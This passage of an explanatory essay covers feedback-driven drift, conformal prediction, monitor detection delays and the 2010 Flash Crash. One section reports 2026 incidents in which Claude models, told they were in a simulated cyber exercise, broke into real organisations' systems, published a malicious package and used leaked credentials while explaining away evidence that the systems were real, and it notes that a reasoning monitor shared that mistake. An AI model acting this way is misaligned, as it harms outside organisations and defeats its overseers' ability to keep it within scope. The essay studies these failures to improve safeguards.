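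Retraining makes the cause harder to trace because a new model may push the data in a new direction. In *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025) trained a network to reverse the drift caused by an earlier model. They tested it in a simulation based on credit data, where it assisted a classifier that was not retrained. After ten rounds of drift in a constant direction, the classifier was 67.5% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. When the model causing the drift was retrained each round, accuracy averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. A correction learned from one model's effects may therefore become unreliable when that model is replaced. Makowski and colleagues know of no public dataset in which drift is confirmed to be caused by a model's own use, so the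 evidence for these methods comes from simulated feedback.

### When an agent chooses its own data

Many learning systems choose what to observe next. A protein-design program, for example, predicts which proteins will glow brightly, has a laboratory make one, and uses the result to choose another. It soon concentrates on unusual proteins, so its errors on earlier proteins don't reliably predict its error on the next. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) named this problem feedback covariate shift. The inputs depend on past data, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed.

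Conformal prediction uses past errors to build an interval that should contain the next outcome at a chosen rate. The standard form assumes that the order of the data carries no information. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that this assumption is unnecessary in principle for any distribution with a probability density. Each past error must instead be weighted by the probability that its observation would have come last, given the unordered collection of all the observations.

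Computing these weights exactly requires knowing the distribution and considering every possible order of the data, which soon becomes impossible. The task is easier when an agent selects its own inputs. If the relation between inputs and outcomes is fixed, it cancels out of the calculation, leaving only the agent's selection probabilities, which its program can output. Prinster and colleagues also approximate the weights using only the last few selections.

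In simulated protein design, the method's intervals contained the true value at the target rate for all ten steps when it used the last three or four selections, while earlier methods fell short. In active learning, where a program selects the examples it is most uncertain about, the method maintained the target rate for 70 steps.

However, some of the intervals were infinitely wide. The method treats the next error as infinite until someone measures it, so a 90% interval becomes infinite if the new observation has more than 10% of the total weight. With 19 past observations and equal weights, the new one has 5%. If the agent's choices give it three times the weight of each old one, its share is 3/22, or about 14%, and the interval covers every possible outcome, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. Limiting how strongly the agent can favour new kinds of input restores finite intervals,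 but the agent then explores somewhat less. Prinster and colleagues call this conflict the "control-consistency dilemma".

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses that limit to control risk directly. The method starts with a policy known to be safe and caps how much more often a new policy may take any action than the safe one does. If the cap is 2 and the safe policy breaks a rule 1% of the time, the new policy can break it at most 2% of the time. The method uses data from the safe policy to find a cap that keeps the expected risk within the user's limit. In protein design, moderate limits sometimes improved results, because the program ran fewer tests on proteins that could not work.

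This calculation assumes that the environment doesn't change, as the researchers state in a footnote. WATCH's weights, which correct for changes in inputs, have the same limitation. They could correct for the change if a delivery fleet chose steeper streets, but not if the fleet made those streets slippery.

People may also react to a new policy. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a robot that learns how far to stay from other agents, which then move differently because the robot has become more cautious. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) accounts for policy updates with a safety margin based on the difference between the old and new policies. The margin protects the system only if engineers can bound how much an update will change the system's behaviour and surroundings.

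### How strong can the feedback be?

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) calculate when reliable prediction intervals are possible even if using a model changes the relation between inputs and outcomes. They measure the strength of this feedback by L, which limits how much the data distribution can change for a given change in the model. Their guarantee applies to the data that a stable model produces.

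If L is 1 or more, no method with a finite amount of data can guarantee informative predictions at the chosen rate in every such environment. When L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², reaching four times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9.

A rough argument explains the square. A small error in the model changes the data by up to L times that error, which can cause a further error of L² times the original, and so on. The total can reach the original error divided by 1 − L. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting this amplification takes 1/(1 − L)² times as much data.

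In the lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the probability of repayment multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any credit score. If a loan changes that probability by 20 percentage points and the density is at most 3, L is 0.6 and the bank needs about six times as much data. These are worst-case results, so a particular bank might need less data. But the bank has to know L, and it can't learn how applicants would respond to a different lending rule just by watching how they respond to the current one.

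### Leaving some cases to chance

A randomised holdout provides evidence that ordinary use of a model doesn't. The operator selects a small share of cases at random and handles them without the model, or without the action it recommends. A bank might approve a random 1% of the applicants it would normally refuse, to find out how many repay. Random selection makes these cases representative of the group they were drawn from. Cornish and colleagues' tests of digital twins work without randomisation, but they can show only that a twin is wrong.

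Hospitals can randomise in milder ways. Feng and colleagues' 2022 paper mentions earlier work that suggests withholding the model's recommendation for some patients when this is ethical. Doctors could still treat those patients, which limits the harm but leaves fewer untreated outcomes to learn from. The 2023 study suggests exploring designs that encourage one treatment rather than assign it, or that adjust the chances of each treatment as evidence arrives.

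Even a small holdout can cause harm. Suppose a hospital flags 20 patients a day who each have a 40% risk of illness, and treatment halves that risk. Withholding treatment from a random 5% affects one patient a day and causes about 73 extra illnesses a year. If the untreated risk rises to 50%, an 80% chance of detecting the rise with an ordinary test at the 5% level requires about 190 untreated patients, who would take more than six months to accumulate. Doubling the holdout would halve that time but double the extra illnesses per year. Withholding a treatment known to work would be very hard to justify. A holdout is easier to justify when doctors don't know whether the treatment helps, or when mistakes lose money rather than harm people's health.

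Operators also have to randomise at the level where the effect occurs. If the delivery fleet let a random tenth of its vehicles brake more gently, all the vehicles would still share the same polished roads, so comparing them could not reveal the wear. The fleet would have to randomise streets, perhaps by avoiding 10 of 40 similar streets and measuring grip on all of them. If braking fell by 0.04 m/s² a week on the streets it used and by 0.01 m/s² on the others, the fleet would be responsible for about 0.03 m/s² of the weekly loss. Moving its traffic onto the remaining 30 streets would increase their load by a third, so the engineers would have to correct for the extra wear.

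## Can detection keep pace with an agent that changes the world?

The delivery fleet can keep its vehicles off some streets to find out how much of the wear it causes. It also needs to know how much grip the road will have lost by the time a monitor raises an alarm. When a vehicle turns onto a polished street, the delay before the alarm depends on how much the grip drops. Gradual wear is too small to detect at first and keeps growing while the monitor collects evidence, so the grip lost by the time of the alarm depends on how fast the fleet wears the road.

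### How far the world moves before the alarm

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the fleet's wear shifts the average residual by r with every sample, and the noise in each sample has a standard deviation of s. After i samples the shift is ri. As with CUSUM, a Gaussian reading adds on average half the square of its shift, measured in standard deviations, to the evidence of a change. After n samples the evidence is

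r²(1² + 2² + … + n²)/2s² ≈ r²n³/6s²

The alarm comes roughly when this total reaches L, the natural logarithm of the average time to false alarm. Solving for n gives the delay, and multiplying the delay by r gives the deviation at the alarm:

n ≈ (6Ls²/r²)^(1/3)

rn ≈ (6Ls²r)^(1/3)

The table uses s = 1 and L = 13.8, which corresponds to one false alarm per million samples.

| Drift per sample (r) | Samples until the alarm | Deviation at the alarm |
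|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 436 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 94 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |

An agent that changes the world 100 times faster sets off the alarm about 22 times sooner, but by then it has changed the world 4.6 times as much.

This limits how fast the world can drift if the alarm is to come in time. Suppose the model stays accurate enough for its purpose until the deviation reaches m, and the system can stop as soon as the alarm sounds. The drift must then stay below about m³/(6Ls²) per sample, which is 0.012 with m = 1 and the other numbers as before. Halving the tolerance m cuts this limit to an eighth, while halving the noise quadruples it. Accepting a false alarm every 1,000 samples instead of every million only doubles the limit. If the system needs another 50 samples to respond, the limit falls to about 0.005, because the world keeps changing during the response.

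For the delivery fleet, suppose a street initially allows braking at 5.5 m/s² and the safety proof requires 5 m/s², so the reserve m is 0.5 m/s². Traffic polishes the road, which reduces braking by 0.04 m/s² a week. One vehicle makes a hard test stop every day, the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the engineers accept one false alarm per 1,000 tests. The alarm comes after about 68 days, when the street has lost 0.39 m/s². If traffic doubles and the fleet still tests once a day, the alarm comes after 43 days, but the loss is 0.49 m/s², almost the whole reserve. If the fleet also doubles its tests, the alarm comes after 34 days and the loss returns to 0.39 m/s². An agent can therefore act faster without changing the world more before the alarm, provided its monitor also measures more often.

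The calculation assumes that the monitor knows the shape of the drift. Not knowing when the drift began or how fast it grows may matter fairly little. If searching over the possibilities raised the threshold by a third, the deviation at the alarm would grow by only 10%, because it scales with the cube root of the threshold. A monitor whose baseline follows recent data can do much worse and may never raise an alarm.

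The sensor also has to stay accurate for months. If its calibration drifts by 0.02 m/s² a week in the direction that hides the wear, the monitor measures only half the loss. In the original example, the alarm would then come after about 108 days, when the real loss is 0.62 m/s² and the reserve is used up.

Finally, the calculation assumes that stopping at the alarm is good enough. This is roughly true of the road. Stopping traffic ends the wear, though it doesn't restore grip, and the fleet can drive more slowly until someone resurfaces the street. But the calculation gives no safe speed for an action that does all its damage before the next sample, because the alarm would come too late.

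### A selling program that followed its own volume

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated it together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

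The regulators focused on a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling program had a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule contains a simple world model in which high volume means plenty of buyers. That was already doubtful when the program started at 2:32 p.m., because waiting buy orders for E-Minis had fallen by 55% since the morning.

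High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, probably bought many of the first contracts, and they soon began to resell. Trading volume rose, partly because of the program's own sales, and the program sold faster because its pace was tied to volume.

A simplified model shows when this kind of feedback makes volume keep growing. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to c contracts of trading in the next minute, including the sale itself, and other trading stays constant. Total volume then settles at 1/(1 − 0.09c) times the other trading. If nobody resells, c is 1 and the program raises volume by about 10%. If c is 5, it raises volume by 82%. If c is above about 11, volume has no steady level and grows until something else changes. Nobody measured c on the day, but the regulators found heavy reselling. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded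 more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

By then, the waiting buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. Tracking those orders would have given very strong evidence that high volume no longer meant there were enough buyers, but a monitor for the program's 9% target could have shown no problem.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover. The program never responded. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51, while prices were rising.

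### What the Flash Crash can show about speed

In 2010 the company sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. It had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a large order, using people and several programs that also factored in price and time. This fits the idea of a speed limit, but comparing two sales on different days can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of a nervous market.

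Critics dispute how much the program mattered. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes Waddell & Reed as saying that markets normally absorb trades of this size easily. The CME added that the company made less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. That makes it hard to blame the program alone, especially as prices rose during more than half of its selling. However, judging by the regulators' figures, the program appears to have been large enough to matter. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors trading for longer-term reasons sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, and the program's 35,000 sales exceeded that gap.

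Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the full record of E-Mini orders to the millisecond. They found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data and thought it highly unlikely that the trader Navinder Sarao had caused the crash by spoofing (placing orders with the intention of cancelling them). They also stress that any conclusion about the cause is uncertain because nobody can rerun the day. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but that doesn't settle whether it caused the crash.

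Watching each trader separately might not have revealed the danger. Slides for *The Flash Crash: The Impact of High Frequency Trading on an Electronic Market* report that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May as they had on the previous three days. If so, the danger came from how their usual behaviour combined with the large sale and the shortage of buyers.

Comparing prices across markets may have given an earlier warning. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, presents suggestive evidence that arbitrage had broken down. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices together by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the more expensive one. According to an article about the study in INSEAD Knowledge, prices stopped matching across markets just before the crash, and the first shares to show this were the first to crash. A monitor could track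 this price gap as a residual, but finding the gap afterwards doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise on other days.

It is also unclear whether the pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a fund tracking the S&P 500 were arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began labelling these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The pause may have been necessary for the feed to make that correction, or the delays may have been only a symptom of heavy trading.

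Other pauses made things worse. Many share-trading firms had programs that stopped when prices moved too far, so that staff could check their data and risks. This was sensible for each firm, but so many withdrew together that some shares had almost no buyers or sellers left. More than 20,000 trades were made at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 p.m. prices, some at a penny and some at $100,000. A fallback that is safe for one agent can therefore change the world in harmful ways when many agents use it at once.

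### Four tests connected to the real internet

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, the instructions contained the faulty world model. Anthropic was using exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, to test how well its Claude models could break into computers. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

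Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first account. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later examined what the models had noticed. Their responses differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would not be acceptable, then concluded that it was in a simulation.
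- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was a replica. Much later it recognised a real company and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. When its assigned target became unavailable, it tried to abort the task, and it tried seven more times later.

The models had evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled only 1% of them that way. For the internal model, the figures were 66% and 31% for the period in which it was considering the question. Other AI models graded these responses, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gaps are large.

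Explaining away each clue separately is harmful because the evidence never accumulates. Suppose the instructions justify odds of 99 to 1 that the environment is simulated, and each new clue is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent clues, the odds favour the real internet by 128 to 99, but an agent that treats every clue as neutral stays at 99 to 1 for a simulation, however many it sees. Even an agent that weighs clues correctly will be slow to notice if the simulation is very realistic. If each clue is only 1.1 times as likely on the real internet, the odds take 49 clues to reverse.

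Even accurate odds are not enough if they don't affect what the agent does. Anthropic replayed the point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

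Reminders also lost their effect quickly. A message restating which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The internal model may have stopped by luck. When Anthropic replayed the moment the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

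A usable exit made a large difference. Anthropic gave the internal model a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it. The model ended the task within four turns every time it was replayed from the point where it found its target gone. The Opus 4.6 version had no working exit when it tried to abort. A fallback therefore needs to be reachable by the agent as well as safe.

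### Who noticed, and when

People and systems outside the models noticed at very different speeds.

| Observer | What it detected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Software repository's automatic security checks | The malicious package | Within about an hour |
| Anthropic's first review | Three incidents, the earliest from April | 24 July |
| Anthropic's follow-up | A fourth incident, from January | August |
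| Two of the affected organisations | Nothing | Anthropic told them |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic examined about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents the next day. The records had existed for months, so the delay was mostly because nobody had looked for this problem. The first search also missed the runs that contained the fourth incident. A later scan of 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

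Even one hour was too long in the repository case, because by then 15 real systems had installed the package and one had leaked credentials that Mythos 5 then used. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that were deliberately checking new packages, which probably limited the harm.

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run would have caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, where the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. New monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment reliably caught these behaviours, but Anthropic built them after learning of the incidents. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of the world can repeat the agent's mistake, just as two monitors that share a sensor can fail together.

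Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. The misconfiguration doesn't explain everything, because the model also took unauthorised actions in a separate incident where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

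### The case for keeping pace

An agent can know what it is about to do, which helps it predict the changes it causes. The delivery fleet may not foresee a frost, but it can plan for the wear from its own traffic. If it can predict 90% of that wear and adjust its speed accordingly, the monitor only has to detect the remaining 10%. Total wear can then accumulate ten times as fast for the same tolerated error.

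The agent can also check a plan against possible changes before carrying it out. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) develops a mathematical framework for this. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes planning when an agent can't observe everything that matters. The framework divides the environment into variables with separate mechanisms and represents each possible shift as a change to one or more of those mechanisms. A planner can then calculate how well a plan would do if, for example, friction fell but visibility stayed the same.

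If the agent doesn't know which shift has occurred, it assigns a probability to every combination of current state and possible shift, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the best achievable reward keeps the mathematical shape that standard planning methods rely on, so those methods can still be used. They report no experiments. The shifts they study aren't caused by the agent's actions, though engineers could model road wear by making grip a variable that each stop reduces.

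Observations may not be enough to identify what changed. In one example, a fair coin starts landing heads 75% of the time. Something might be turning half the tails into heads, or turning all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. But if the same thing happened to a coin that would otherwise land heads 90% of the time, the first change would give 95% heads and the second 55%. A plan that relies on one explanation could therefore fail badly even though the model matches all the data so far.

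Limiting step size also helps by giving the monitor time between changes. Suppose an agent makes one change that can shift the residual by at most 1, then waits for 28 samples, about the time needed to detect an abrupt shift of that size. With the same noise and false-alarm rate as before, the agent can shift the residual by an average of 0.036 per sample, three times the limit for steady drift. The monitor detects an abrupt shift sooner because the whole shift is present from the start. This works only if an unexpected shift of 1 does no harm while the agent waits.

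Engineers can also require the agent to stay in conditions where its model is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the safety specification for a physics-based world model forbid moving the system into conditions where the theories might be inaccurate. A barrier outside the agent can enforce such a rule. Anthropic believes that the 2026 incidents would not have happened if its partner's test environments had been isolated as intended, regardless of how the models interpreted them. Such barriers need testing too, since neither company knew that the environments were not isolated.

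### When small actions have large effects

All these measures assume that someone can put an upper limit on the effects of a single action. Limiting the size of the action doesn't necessarily limit its effects. Publishing a package was a small action for Mythos 5, but its effects depended on how many strangers installed it. Waiting after publication would have revealed the problem, but the package was already running on their systems. Before taking actions like this, the agent needs permission or a safe way to rehearse them, because measuring the effects later can't prevent the harm.

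An agent can also trigger new mechanisms that its checks don't measure. The selling program could have checked its predicted share of trading perfectly and still missed the loss of buyers. The delivery fleet could measure grip every day and not notice that its heavy vehicles were cracking a water pipe under the street. A slower fleet gives engineers more time to find such a problem, but the extra time helps only if someone eventually measures something the problem affects.

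People's reactions are particularly hard to bound because they can change abruptly. Traders who tolerated falling prices at 2:40 p.m. had left the market minutes later. If one cyclist discovers that delivery vehicles always give way and tells a thousand others, the fleet's gradual activity produces a sudden change in how cyclists behave. A bound on the rate of change based on past drift wouldn't cover it.

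Dalrymple and colleagues propose handling human behaviour with nondeterminism. The world model lists everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must prove the system safe for every item on the list. If people's habits change but stay within the list, the guarantee still holds and no monitor needs to detect the change.

For the delivery fleet, the model might allow pedestrians to move in any direction at up to 2 m/s. A vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² takes two seconds to stop from 10 m/s. A pedestrian can cover 4 m in that time, so the vehicle has to slow down for anyone within 4 m of its path. Someone standing a metre from the path could step into it within half a second, so the vehicle can pass them at no more than 2.5 m/s, or 9 km/h. The guarantee covers bold pedestrians as well as timid ones, but the vehicle would have to drive very slowly along a busy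 street. The guarantee also fails if someone runs at 4 m/s, although a monitor could detect that from one clear observation.

### The dispute over models and monitors

Some doubt that world models can support strong guarantees at all. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof needs a complete set of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to one. Even with such rules, engineers would struggle to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Better automated provers don't answer this objection, because it concerns the rules and data that go into a proof.

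In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't see this as a substitute for making general AI systems safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even with perfect physics, we couldn't determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from data, including the remaining uncertainty in the model, and using only as much detail as the safety specification requires. This is convincing for the delivery vehicle, which needs a lower limit on braking but no theory of rubber chemistry. It is much less so for a system that designs new drugs, because the missing facts determine whether the result is safe.

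Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some limits are fundamental. One result is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Engineers can avoid having to solve every case by designing a system so that the properties they care about are easy to check, as ModelPlex does by reducing a proof to short arithmetic formulas. This approach doesn't help with a large neural network that wasn't designed to be checked.

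Monitoring is an obvious way to deal with an incomplete model, but it is least reliable for the changes that sceptics worry about most. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming distribution shift because they think powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations. They use this to argue against relying on tests alone, but it is also a reason to doubt a monitor that engineers have tested only on familiar kinds of change.

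They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument has some merit, because a plan with many steps usually fails if the planner misunderstands the world. But a plan can succeed even if the planner is wrong about something that matters only to other people. Mythos 5, for example, carried out well over a thousand actions and got its package installed on real computers while repeatedly stating that none of them were real.
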